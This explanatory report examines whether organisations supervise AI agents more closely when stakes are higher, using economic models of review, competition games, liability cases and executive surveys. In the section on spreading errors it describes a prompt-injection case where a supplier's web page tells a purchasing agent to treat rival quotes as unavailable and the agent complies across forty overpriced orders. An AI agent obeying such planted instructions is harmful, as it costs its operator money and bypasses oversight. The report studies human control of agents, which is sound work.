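# Do buyers keep AI agents under tighter human control when the stakes are higher?

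## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or moving money. An organisation using an agent has to decide how much the agent may do before a person reviews its work. A bank could have an employee confirm every payment the agent prepares, or it could let the agent make the payments and check a sample a month later. The choice matters to the bank, which pays the employee's wages and covers some of the cost of mistakes, and to the customers whose money the agent moves.

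Some optimists about AI risk expect self-interest to lead organisations to choose the right level of control over AI agents. They reason that the more serious an error would be, the more closely buyers will want to supervise the system. If they are right, banks, hospitals and power companies will keep agents under close control whether or not the law requires it.

### The optimists' case

The best-known version of this claim is in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI, like electricity and the internet, is powerful, spreads slowly, and can be controlled by the people and institutions that use it.

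In earlier work, Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods, mainly regression. They attribute much of the slow adoption of newer methods to safety, because complex models fail in ways that testing misses. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis from Epic, a health records company. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing the model had partly relied on the doctor's own diagnosis. From cases like this they infer very strong "speed limits" on AI in highly consequential tasks, and they predict that adoption there will stay slow.

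Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptical of requiring human approval for every decision. They argue that it removes most of the benefit of automation, so it either becomes rubber-stamping or loses out to a less safe competitor. They prefer arrangements between that extreme and full delegation: audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, automatic cut-offs, and tight limits on what a system can access. Firms will always be tempted to hand over larger tasks from end to end, they say, but doing so makes systems harder to understand and control, and those risks "will act as a natural check against ceding too much control". They expect market forces to do more than regulation to keep AI under control, because "poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense". Regulation should reinforce this effect and fill gaps.

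They also expect trust to build up in stages, which they regard as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. A system has to perform reliably in minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones, so one that takes instructions absurdly literally would fail early, while failures do little harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor name several places where the mechanism breaks down. Races to the bottom on safety were common in steamboats, mining, meatpacking and early aviation, because companies could push the costs of accidents onto others, and customers and workers could not easily judge the danger. Those races ended, they say, once regulation made the companies bear the costs. Social media is a harder case than cars, because people can usually trace the fault in a car crash and the maker's reputation suffers at once, whereas researchers still dispute what harm recommendation feeds do. A deployer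 might also be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be little comfort. They leave military AI out of the analysis. In a follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute (2026), they add that attackers can do harm without going through slow organisational adoption, so their argument about misuse relies on society's defences instead.

The remaining claim covers civilian organisations whose mistakes are traceable and expensive to the organisations themselves. That still includes much of banking and medicine.

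Critics doubt that buyers keep tighter control even when the stakes are high. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the fast-progress scenario *AI 2027*, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most conservative actors, while the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital may deliberate at length over a sepsis tool while its doctors use chatbots on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. They add that most tasks are mundane even in risky professions. The 76% and 12% figures measure different things, and neither shows how carefully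 the doctors checked the chatbot's answers.

Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), directly disputes the claim about business sense. It argues that AI laboratories in a race have reason to tolerate errors if doing so makes them faster, and that a system can be dangerous without being error-prone, since one failure could be enough. The first point concerns developers more than their customers. The second is a bigger problem for the optimists, because customers learn to supervise from frequent small errors, and they get no such lesson from a rare disaster until it happens.

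### Buyers, stakes and forms of oversight

A buyer is the organisation or person that pays for an AI system and decides how to deploy it. A hospital is a buyer, and so is a doctor who uses a private chatbot subscription at work, though the two may want quite different levels of caution. Their patients are not buyers, even though the system's actions affect them.

Stakes have three parts: how much harm an error can do, how far anyone can undo it, and who bears it. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, offers a usable scale for the second part. R0 actions have no external effect, R1 actions reverse automatically, R2 actions can be reversed only with effort or compensation, and R3 actions are irreversible. A mistaken draft in a lender's own files belongs in R0, and a transfer to a fraudster's account is probably close to R3.

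The third part matters because self-interest gives buyers a reason to prevent only the harm they bear themselves. If an agent approves a bad loan, the lender loses money. If it wrongly refuses a good one, the lender loses a little interest, but the applicant may miss out on a house. Economists call harm to people other than the decision-maker an externality.

Stakes also depend more on the action than on the industry. Narayanan and Kapoor note that risk can vary more between tasks within a field than between fields. For example, an insurer may use AI to read scanned forms or to decide claims. Comparing "finance" with "retail" can therefore mislead. The measure of stakes must also exclude autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person deciding or confirming. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) counts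 autonomy among the things that make an agent risky, along with the scope and reversibility of its actions. That is sensible for managing risk, but it would spoil a test of whether risk leads buyers to limit autonomy, because autonomy would be part of both the measure of risk and the outcome being tested.

Human oversight comes in degrees. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. IMDA uses four levels, from a person approving every action to a person at most auditing afterwards. Three broad forms are enough for most purposes, and a single mortgage lender could use all three.

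Suppose the lender has an agent that collects documents, checks applications and releases funds. Under **per-action approval**, the agent prepares each letter, file change and transfer, and a loan officer must confirm it before it takes effect.

Under **review by exception**, the agent acts alone except in cases that a rule or another system sends to a person. For example, it might approve any loan application below a set amount if the stated income matches the tax records, and pass the rest to an underwriter, the employee who decides whether to lend. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends automated policy for low-risk, reversible actions and human review for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or low-confidence.

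Under **audit after the fact**, the agent acts without a human checking first, and the lender examines a sample of its actions later. Mortgage lending already has such a procedure for loans in general. Fannie Mae, a large American company that buys mortgages from lenders, requires them in its *Selling Guide* to select closed loans for review at least monthly. The selection must include random and discretionary samples, and the lender must finish each cycle within 90 days. The money has gone out by then, so an audit can reveal a pattern of errors and prevent later ones, but it cannot stop the errors it finds.

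A buyer that stops approving every action and reviews only exceptions may still care about control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve each action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them. It recommends choosing the points for human decisions according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. A lender that drops approval for letters but keeps it for transfers may have more useful oversight than before, because its staff now have time to look at the transfers.

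### Why supervision alone proves little

Suppose a survey found that lenders have a person approve nearly all the large transfers their AI agents prepare, but almost none of the address changes. That result would fit at least three explanations, so it would not by itself confirm that buyers keep agents under tighter control when the stakes are higher.

The lenders may want the control because a lost transfer costs them more than an employee's time. The law may require it, as the European Union's AI Act does for some high-risk uses. Or the agents may still be so unreliable that any lender who let them move large sums unsupervised would soon lose money. All three explanations would produce the same survey result today but different results later. Supervision should fade as agents improve if unreliability is the reason for it, while legally required supervision should be limited to the uses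 the law covers and end if the law is repealed. Supervision would outlast both changes only if lenders themselves still want it.

The optimists' own evidence mixes the three. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the limits on AI in consequential tasks are "often enforced through regulation", and give American supervision of medical devices as an example. The sepsis tool is an example of unreliability. They also find that safer self-driving car companies did better commercially, with the more careful Waymo pulling ahead of Cruise and Uber. But they say that Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, which was a regulator's decision. When they explain why doctors will not hand their decisions to ChatGPT, they cite malpractice liability, professional codes and device regulation along with the doctors' own understanding of the risks. None of this refutes them, since they never said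 that markets would work alone, but their examples cannot show how much caution would remain without the rules.

A lack of supervision is also hard to interpret, because a buyer who values control may still decide that oversight isn't worth it. Oversight can be expensive, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it can undermine an agent's main selling point, its ability to work alone.

### Four tests

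The claim can be tested once it is split into four questions. Do higher-stakes actions get more human oversight (gradient)? Does that oversight last as AI systems improve and competitors move faster (persistence)? Do buyers want it when no rule requires it (choice)? Does it catch errors (effectiveness)?

| Test | Would count for the claim | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A buyer requires approval for costly or irreversible actions and lets cheap, reversible ones through | Buyers use one setting for everything, or review most closely whatever is easiest to review |
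| Persistence | Buyers keep approval for high-stakes steps, or relax it only after measuring reliability | Buyers relax it out of habit or because a competitor did, with no new evidence about errors |
| Choice | Buyers go beyond the legal minimum, or pay for oversight where no rule applies | Oversight ends where the mandate ends |
| Effectiveness | Reviewers catch planted errors at a normal workload and can stop the action | Reviewers approve planted errors, or have no power to block anything |

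The gradient is the easiest of these to observe, but records of agents in use leave out the most cautious decisions. A buyer worried about an action can forbid the agent to take it. For example, a lender that never connects its agent to the payment system has chosen the strictest control available, yet its logs will contain no payment approvals. The high-stakes actions that do appear in such records therefore come from buyers who were already willing to allow them.

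A fair test of whether tight control persists has to allow for some loosening, because even the optimists expect it. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team agree that, until AI systems match top humans at nearly everything, industries will slowly hand over tasks as they become convinced that AI is reliable enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also allows approval requirements to be relaxed when agents demonstrate reliability. A fall in human approvals is therefore weak evidence unless we know why it happened. If a lender raises its threshold for human review after a year of audited results, it is behaving as the optimists predict, but not if it does so the week after a rival advertises instant mortgages. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they had seen no rapid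 adoption of AI in consequential tasks, even where there was no regulation, and named the speed of adoption as a key measure to track.

It is difficult to tell how much oversight buyers choose freely, because much of their caution comes from pressures that are neither free preference nor direct command. The main one is liability. A firm that supervises its agent for fear of lawsuits is protecting its profits, but courts and legislatures created the threat, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves list liability among the tools of regulation. Contracts also create pressure, as when a lender audits its loans because Fannie Mae, a business partner, requires it. The best evidence would come from buyers who keep or drop oversight when a rule changes and little else does, or from similar buyers under different laws.

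A buyer can pass all three tests and still have only nominal oversight, which exists on paper but rarely changes an outcome. People asked to approve many actions in a row pay less and less attention (approval fatigue). They also tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias). *R-BED* therefore treats human involvement as "not itself a control" and gives credit for it only after a test with seeded errors, which are mistakes planted on purpose, at a realistic workload. It gives no credit if the reviewer cannot block or reverse the action. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests adding known-bad outputs to the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

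Planted errors matter because the measures that are easier to collect are hard to interpret. IMDA advises organisations to monitor how often reviewers override an agent and how quickly they respond. If a lender's underwriters overrule its agent in only one case out of a thousand, the agent may be excellent, or the underwriters may have stopped checking its decisions.

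## When it pays a buyer to review an agent's actions

Suppose a lender's underwriters overrule its AI agent in one case out of a thousand. The lender has to decide whether to keep paying them to review the agent's decisions. If buyers keep people in control of agents out of self-interest, the lender will weigh the cost of each review against the loss it prevents. A simple model shows how that comparison changes as stakes rise, agents improve and competitors move faster.

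### The basic inequality

Let p be the chance that the agent gets an action wrong, d the share of wrong actions that a reviewer catches, L the loss to the buyer if a wrong action goes through, and c the cost of one review, including the delay. On average, a review saves the buyer p × d × L. It pays when

**p × d × L > c**

Suppose a review costs the lender $5, the agent gets 1% of its actions wrong, and reviewers catch half of the errors. Review then saves money on average if an error would cost more than $1,000. Now suppose the lender switches to an agent that gets 0.1% of its actions wrong, and the reviewers catch only 13.6% of the errors, as happened in one experiment on human approval. The break-even loss rises to about $36,800. Reviewing a $20,000 transfer was worth $5 with the old agent but no longer is, although the money is just as hard to get back. The better agent alone would have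 raised the break-even loss to $10,000, and the weaker reviewers alone would have raised it to about $3,700.

This is a version of the cost-loss model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates, traces the model to 1977. In its example, a 30% chance of a fault justifies a review that costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not one that costs 40%.

Other things being equal, higher stakes therefore favour review, as the optimists claim. A self-interested buyer has more reason to review a large transfer than a small one. But if the agent's error rate falls tenfold, the same action is still worth reviewing only if the loss at stake was already well above the threshold for review, or if reviews become much cheaper.

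High stakes do not guarantee careful review either. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of software developers who use coding agents, found that those who knew of security incidents involving agents were no more careful about approvals than other developers.

Reviewers can also introduce errors. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, a framework for systems that read invoices and bank statements, recommends recording how often reviewers change output that was correct. Under Lonkar's rule, review is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an error by more than c/L, where c is the cost of review and L is the loss from an error. When L is very large, almost any improvement justifies the cost, but review that raises the chance of an error is not worthwhile at any L. For example, if an agent errs in 0.1% of cases and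 a reviewer catches half of those errors but spoils 0.1% of the correct cases, the error rate rises to about 0.15%, and higher stakes make the review more harmful.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) gives a similar condition for cases that a model hands over entirely. Accuracy improves only if the reviewer is more accurate than the model on those cases. The problem is milder for approvals, because wrongly refusing a correct payment usually only delays it. Still, once agents become more reliable than the people who check them, a buyer who cares about getting a high-stakes decision right may have a reason to remove the human reviewer.

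A buyer can also respond to high stakes by paying for a more reliable agent. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing firms that rent an AI model from one provider and bear all the costs of its accidents. To cut those costs, the firms either train a safer model on their own data or pay the provider for more safety training. In such a market, demand for safety rises with the stakes, but firms may spend the money on lowering p, which weakens the case for human review.

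### What a check costs and which actions deserve one

A reviewer's wage is only part of c, because other applications wait while an underwriter looks at one. *Queue & AI* (2026) values reviewer time by the extra waiting it causes in the rest of the queue, and derives a level of risk below which a draft is not worth checking. That level rises as the queue gets longer, so a busy lender would leave unchecked some actions that a less busy one would check, even if both face the same losses.

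The cost of review also depends on the kind of work. *The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026) tested four AI models, each in three set-ups, on six document tasks from regulated finance. Accuracy was perfect when the models copied fixed fields from fund documents and about 80% when they reconciled accounts. If the tool gave no indication of its confidence, a reviewer would have to check everything, because nothing showed where errors were likely. Requiring the tool to cite its sources and state its confidence cut the share needing review to 49% and kept the remaining errors within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool check its own work as well cut the share to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long as the plain version and met the error limit slightly less often. Ahuja calculated these shares without observing human reviewers, and most of the documents were synthetic and cleaner than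 real ones.

Ahuja concludes that an AI tool can pay even with full review if checking takes much less effort than doing the work, but not if it takes nearly as much. This complicates the optimists' case, because the cost of review, c, may rise along with the loss from an error, L. An underwriter who checks an address change compares two lines of text, while one who checks a loan decision may have to redo most of it. If the loan review takes $200 of the underwriter's time, the agent errs in 1% of cases, and the underwriter catches half the errors, then review pays only when an error would lose the buyer more than $40,000.

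Buyers can save review time by checking only part of an action. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this with AI reviewers, using 540 separate sessions of Anthropic's Claude. The instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking every line of a draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error. But a single lookup caught 32% of the planted errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would, so by the same arithmetic one lookup is worthwhile from an error rate of about 1.6%. The experiment does not show how people would behave, but it does show why a buyer might reasonably choose a partial check if the first lookup finds the most errors.

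*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral* shows that when there are too few reviewers to check every action that deserves it, the cheapest policy is to review the cases with the largest expected saving. That saving depends on the probability of an error, p, as well as the loss it would cause, L. A $5,000 action that the agent gets wrong 2% of the time has an expected loss of $100, while a $50,000 action with an error rate of 0.1% has an expected loss of $50. If both are equally easy to check, a sensible buyer reviews the $5,000 action first. So if usage records show that oversight doesn't rise consistently with the stakes, that doesn't always mean buyers are careless.

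The hardest quantity to know is p, especially for rare and valuable actions. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) studied 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. They grouped decisions by type of step, amount, context and whether a person or a system had acted. About 12.5% of decisions fell into combinations of these with fewer than 1,000 precedents. Their simulated agent hands a step to a person if there are too few precedents, if past practice makes the next step hard to predict, or if the amount is large. The buyer has to set the rule on amounts, because the paper's cost formula applies the same penalty to every error.

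Lonkar stresses that zero observed errors do not mean zero risk. If an agent makes 1,000 transfers without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each review costs $5 and reviews catch half the errors, reviewing transfers above about $3,300 might still save money. This is one of the better arguments for expecting caution to last, because a lender that makes only a few hundred very large transfers a year would need years to establish that its agent is reliable enough to make them alone.

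### When errors spread

The inequality applies to each action separately, but an agent that misreads one document may repeat the mistake in every action that relies on it. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (October 2026), in the book-length preprint *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give the example of a purchasing agent that can place orders of up to 50,000 rupees. One supplier's web page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent obeys and buys from the only supplier left, at 20% above the market price. It places forty such orders before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page once would have placed one.

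They express the cost of running an agent, per action, as

**T(a) = c_r(1 − a) + h·a(1 + βa)**

Here a is the share of actions that the agent takes without human review, from 0 to 1. The cost of reviewing one action is c_r, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action before any spreading, which corresponds to p × L above. The parameter β measures how strongly errors spread. Errors stay isolated when β is zero, while at 1.5 an agent with no human review causes 2.5 times as much harm per action as it would without spreading.

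The first term is the bill for reviewers and the second is the harm from unreviewed actions. A small increase in autonomy saves c_r and adds h + 2βha. The total cost is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

**a\* = (c_r − h) / (2βh)**

The agent should do nothing without review if the result is negative, and work entirely alone if it is above 1. Darapaneni and colleagues set β at 1.5 and apply the formula to three agents.

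| Agent | Harm relative to review cost (h/c_r) | Calculation | Best share without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 0.30 | 0.70 / 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Medium stakes | 0.80 | 0.20 / 2.40 | 0.08 |
| High stakes | above 1 | negative | 0 |

The medium-stakes result confirms that the paper used a β of 1.5. The paper describes the low-stakes agent's harm as a third of the review cost, but exactly a third would give 0.67. The published figure of 0.78 requires either a ratio of harm to review cost of 0.30 or a β of about 1.3.

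Review is worth more when errors spread. With β at zero, errors don't spread, and the low- and medium-stakes agents would both work entirely alone because a review costs more than the harm it prevents. With β at 1.5, the buyer does best to review 92% of the medium-stakes agent's actions. If that agent's error rate halves, h/c_r falls to 0.40 and the best share to review drops to 50%.

The formula also assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only a share d of the errors, and the errors they miss do not spread, the numerator becomes c_r − dh. If reviewers miss half the errors, the medium-stakes agent should take 25% of its actions alone instead of 8%, and even an agent whose expected harm is 1.2 times the review cost should take 11% alone.

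All these numbers are illustrative. Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. They suggest that readers log a week of an agent's actions, record which were reviewed and which were harmful, and calculate their own ratio and β. Until someone does this at scale, the formula shows the direction of each factor's effect but little about its size.

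They also apply a limit from information security. Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, a firm should spend no more than about 37% of an expected loss on preventing it, because the last of the risk is the most expensive to remove. A lender that expects to lose $1 million a year to agent errors would spend at most $370,000 on reviewers, logs and automatic cut-offs. Even a buyer who bears all the harm will therefore not pay to prevent all of it.

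### Cheap work and expensive checks

So far the review cost has stayed the same while agents improve. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy on that contrast. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling fast, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience.

In the simplest version of their model, the cost to automate a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing power. More computing power makes every task cheaper to automate. The cost to verify a task is

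**c_H = w × t_fb / S_nm**

where w is the wage of an expert, t_fb is the time until the true outcome becomes known, and S_nm is the expert's accumulated experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while the result of a venture capital investment takes years. During those years somebody is responsible for a possible mistake that nobody can yet see, and Catalini, Hui and Wu count that responsibility as part of the cost. Doubling the computing power halves the cost to automate and leaves the cost to verify unchanged.

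A firm automates a task when doing so costs less than a worker's wage. It can afford to verify the result when that costs less than its verification budget, B, the most it will pay for safety on that task. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | Verification within budget | Verification over budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe Industrial Zone: agents do the work and people can check it | Runaway Risk Zone: agents can do the work, but nobody can afford to check it |
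| **Expensive to automate** | Human Artisan Zone: people do the work, and others can check it | Pure Tacit Zone: people do the work, and others have to trust them |

As computing gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Those with affordable checks become safe to automate, and the others enter the Runaway Risk Zone. One of the paper's examples of an unaffordable check is auditing every line of a massive AI-written codebase.

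Verification could become more expensive. Experts learn by doing routine work, which agents take over first. If the next generation of underwriters has half the experience, the cost to verify doubles in the formula, unless their wages fall too. Experts' corrections also become training data for better agents, which speeds up the automation of their field.

Firms may still use agents in the Runaway Risk Zone. A firm saves the wages immediately, and it compares the cost of verification only with the part of the harm it expects to pay for. For example, when an agent wrongly refuses a good loan applicant, the lender might lose $300 in profit and the applicant $10,000. If a review costs $5, the agent's error rate is 1% and reviewers catch half the errors, the lender saves money by skipping the review, because it is worth only $1.50 to the lender, although it is worth $51.50 to the lender and applicant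 together.

In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, a firm's verification budget rises with its liability and with the number of agents it runs, and falls as the agents become better aligned with what people want. If the firm pays for none of the harm, the budget drops to the minimum. They also expect firms to verify too little because some of the benefits, such as better tools and shared knowledge about failures, go to everyone.

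Yet they predict that firms will hire expert reviewers where failure is expensive for the firm, as in health care, financial services and defence. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict much the same, so close supervision at a bank gives little reason to prefer one view to the other. A better test is uses where an error does great harm to outsiders but little to the buyer, because there the model predicts weak oversight despite the high stakes.

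The theory has no data to support its central assumption that verification stays expensive. Ahuja's results suggest that it can become cheaper, since citations and confidence scores halved the amount to review. Catalini, Hui and Wu accept that better tools for seeing what agents do would help. They are more sceptical of having AI check AI, because two similar systems may miss the same errors, so that more work appears verified while more errors get through. The AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* caught every planted error when they checked every line, but planted errors cannot show whether a reviewer would miss the same mistakes as the draft's author.

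### Two competing lenders

A buyer may drop review under pressure from a rival, even when review saves it more than it costs. Suppose two mortgage lenders use the same agent, and each decides whether to have people review the agent's work. Each would earn $10 million a year before the costs of review and errors. Review costs $2 million and, for simplicity, catches every error. Without review, errors at each lender cost the lender $3 million and its customers $4 million. If only one lender skips review, it can offer faster decisions and takes $3 million of profit from the other.

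A lender without competitors would choose review, because it costs $2 million and saves $3 million. With a competitor, the annual profits in millions of dollars are as follows, with lender A's profit first in each pair.

| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 8, 8 | 5, 10 |
| **A skips review** | 10, 5 | 7, 7 |

If B reviews, A earns $10 million by skipping review and $8 million by reviewing. If B skips, A earns $7 million by skipping and $5 million by reviewing. Skipping earns A $2 million more in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both lenders skip, and each earns $7 million instead of the $8 million it would have earned if both had reviewed. Their customers bear $8 million of harm in total.

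Now suppose the law makes each lender pay for all the harm its agent does. This lowers profits only for a lender that skips review, because it pays $7 million for errors instead of $3 million.

| | B reviews | B skips review |
|---|---|---|
| **A reviews** | 8, 8 | 5, 6 |
| **A skips review** | 6, 5 | 3, 3 |

Each lender now does better by reviewing, whatever the other does. In this game, a lender still reviews when the harm it bears is greater than $5 million, which is the cost of review plus the profit it would lose to a faster rival. Competition in effect adds that lost profit, g, to the right-hand side of the basic inequality, which becomes p × d × L > c + g.

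Whether liability makes review worthwhile also depends on how good the reviewers are. If they catch only half the errors, review saves a fully liable lender $3.5 million, less than the $5 million needed to justify it, and both lenders skip it again. They would still have a strong reason to prevent errors some other way, such as by setting tighter limits on what the agent can do.

The lenders in this game choose only once, but firms that interact repeatedly can sometimes restrain each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two AI developers choose their speed at every moment, and neither has to obey a regulator. When neither developer is ahead, both pause as long as their technology is not too far ahead of what safety research can handle. Once it is too far ahead, both race. Restraint becomes easier if the firms bear some of the harm to society.

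A different game, in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), shows that a delayed penalty can be a weak signal. In every round, unsafe development moves a company forward 1.5 steps, compared with 1 for safe development, and has a higher payoff. Its only drawback is a growing risk of losing everything when the game ends, after nine rounds on average.

Both games are about companies that develop AI, and their payoffs, like those of the two lenders, are assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same pressures in general terms, saying that many harms fall on third parties and that firms that spend heavily on reducing risk may fall behind faster rivals. The size of g in real markets has to be determined from the measured effects of competition. It could even be negative, if customers prefer the more careful lender.

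### Liability, reputation and harm that is hard to trace

The optimists' reply centers on that last possibility. They think many real markets resemble the second table, because courts and customers punish careless firms. Pal and Bhattacharya mention two cases that support this view. Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation after its customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. McDonald's ended a trial of AI voice ordering at its drive-throughs after persistent mistakes with orders. The stakes were low in both cases, but the errors came to light and the customers knew whom to blame.

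Liability can also create a market for oversight. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect that once liability puts a price on failures, software companies will compete by insuring the results of their agents' work. A seller that has to compensate customers for mistakes has its own reason to check what the agents do, so it would take over part of the decision about review from the buyer.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example, in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the self-driving car industry, where they believe safety helped to cause commercial success. They compare four companies. Waymo expanded cautiously, published safety information voluntarily and had the best safety results. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had worse results and was about to shut down when they wrote. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Critics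 often accused Tesla of using its customers as test subjects. It faced lawsuits and attention from regulators, but Narayanan and Kapoor thought it was too early to say how much this would hurt the company.

Four companies are a small sample, and comparing them cannot separate the effects of reputation and regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor call regulation's role "small but helpful", but they also say that the threat of losing a licence kept all the companies in check, and a regulator did take away Cruise's. A company that can lose its licence can lose its entire business over harm that falls mostly on other people. In the two-lender game, that raises L far above the cost of any one crash. The example is therefore good evidence that cautious companies can win when a regulator has this power, but weaker evidence about markets where nobody has it.

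The example also depends on harm that people can trace, so social media is a harder case for the optimists. Competition from TikTok pushed other social media companies to rely more on recommendation algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some future uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

Agents can make tracing harder because several causes combine. In the purchasing example, the overpriced orders resulted from the supplier's web page, the search that retrieved it, the model that followed its instructions, the company's decision to let the agent place orders, and the month between reviews. Darapaneni and colleagues argue that liability can work only if each step from the data to the action is recorded, so that a court can divide the blame. A buyer that keeps no such record saves money and may be harder to sue.

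Each of the two lenders already bears $3 million of the harm and will choose review only if it bears more than $5 million. Liability for the customers' $4 million must therefore add more than $2 million. If courts award only the actual damage, they must trace more than half of it to the lender. Otherwise, both lenders will skip review as before.

Within the same lender, some errors are much easier to trace than others. If the agent sends money to the wrong account, the lender will probably hear about it within days. If the agent wrongly refuses an applicant, the applicant and the lender may never learn of the mistake. The lender therefore has good reason to review transfers but little reason to review refusals, even if a refusal means the applicant loses a house.

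## What buyers and users say in surveys

Since 2025, consultants and university researchers have surveyed executives, engineers, software developers and the public about human control of AI agents. Most respondents want a person involved somewhere. The evidence that they want more human involvement when the stakes are higher is much weaker, partly because few of the surveys measured stakes.

### Executives at large companies

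KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm, surveys senior leaders of American companies every quarter. For the June 2026 edition of its *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey*, 204 leaders from organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion responded between 28 April and 25 May.

The survey question closest to the optimists' claim is whether a company has identified high-risk uses in which AI may not make decisions on its own. Cybersecurity Dive reported that 43% of leaders said yes in the first quarter of 2026, and KPMG found 49% in the third quarter. Other questions cover human oversight more generally. The table combines them with figures from three KPMG sources: the *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2025), a survey of 130 leaders in late 2025, and *As AI Agents Scale Across the Enterprise, Who Is Accountable* (2026).

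| What the leaders said | Share of leaders |
|---|---|
| AI may not decide alone in some high-risk uses | 43% (Q1 2026), 49% (Q3 2026) |
| A person validates the agents' outputs | 22% (Q1 2025), 63% (Q1 2026), 52% (Q2 2026) |
| Agents get no access to sensitive data without human oversight | 45% (Q2 2025), 63% (Q3 2025), 60% (Q4 2025) |
| The company is not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and will require human oversight | 45% (Q2 2025), 61% (Q3 2025) |

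A ban on autonomous decisions is about the strictest control possible, so roughly half of these companies report much tighter control when the stakes are higher, at least in their policies. The other half are harder to interpret, because a company without a list of banned uses might supervise everything closely, supervise nothing, or have no agents yet.

KPMG also does not define "high-risk". One company might take it to mean payments above $10 million, and another might include any message to a customer. A third might include any task its agents still do badly, so its answer would reflect reliability more than stakes.

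The most popular control in the second quarter of 2026 was what KPMG describes as a person who validates outputs "but does not oversee each agentic action or decision". This control is limited because the agent can act before the person reviews its output. A lawyer can correct an agent's draft contract before anyone signs it, but if the agent emailed three suppliers while preparing the draft, the lawyer sees the contract only after the emails have gone out.

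The trend in 2025 fits the optimists' view. Companies moved quickly from experiments to real use, and the share requiring validation nearly tripled in a year. That share then fell by 11 points in one quarter. With about 200 respondents in each survey, chance could produce a nine- or ten-point difference, so neither this drop nor the six-point rise in bans is strong evidence that policies changed.

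Companies' caution comes partly from the law. When KPMG asked what triggers a decision to override an AI output, the most common answer was a conflict with legal or regulatory requirements (47%), followed by low confidence or quality scores (43%). Only 29% named a risk threshold that the company had set in advance, and 33% said that overrides happened case by case without formal criteria. In KPMG's separate survey of 100 technology leaders, 40% named risk thresholds, but legal conflicts still came first, at 51%. In early 2026, 67% of banking leaders told KPMG that they had banned autonomous decisions in some high-risk uses, compared with 43% for companies in general. Either higher stakes or closer regulation could explain the difference.

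Many companies also doubt they have the people to oversee agents. In the second quarter of 2026, 43% of leaders named human oversight skills, such as judging when to escalate a problem, among their biggest challenges in deploying agents. The figure was 67% among technology leaders.

KPMG has a commercial interest in these results because it advises companies on adopting AI. It used the rise from 22% to 63% to argue that companies should build human validation into daily work. The executives also have a reason to give the answer that makes their company look careful.

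### The engineers who build agents

Engineers know more than executives about what an agent can do before it has to stop. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams and ran an online survey between April and November 2025. They recruited through agent conferences, a Berkeley online course and social media, and received 306 responses. Their main analysis covers the 86 that described systems in use or in a pilot. Amazon, Google, IBM and other technology companies helped fund the work.

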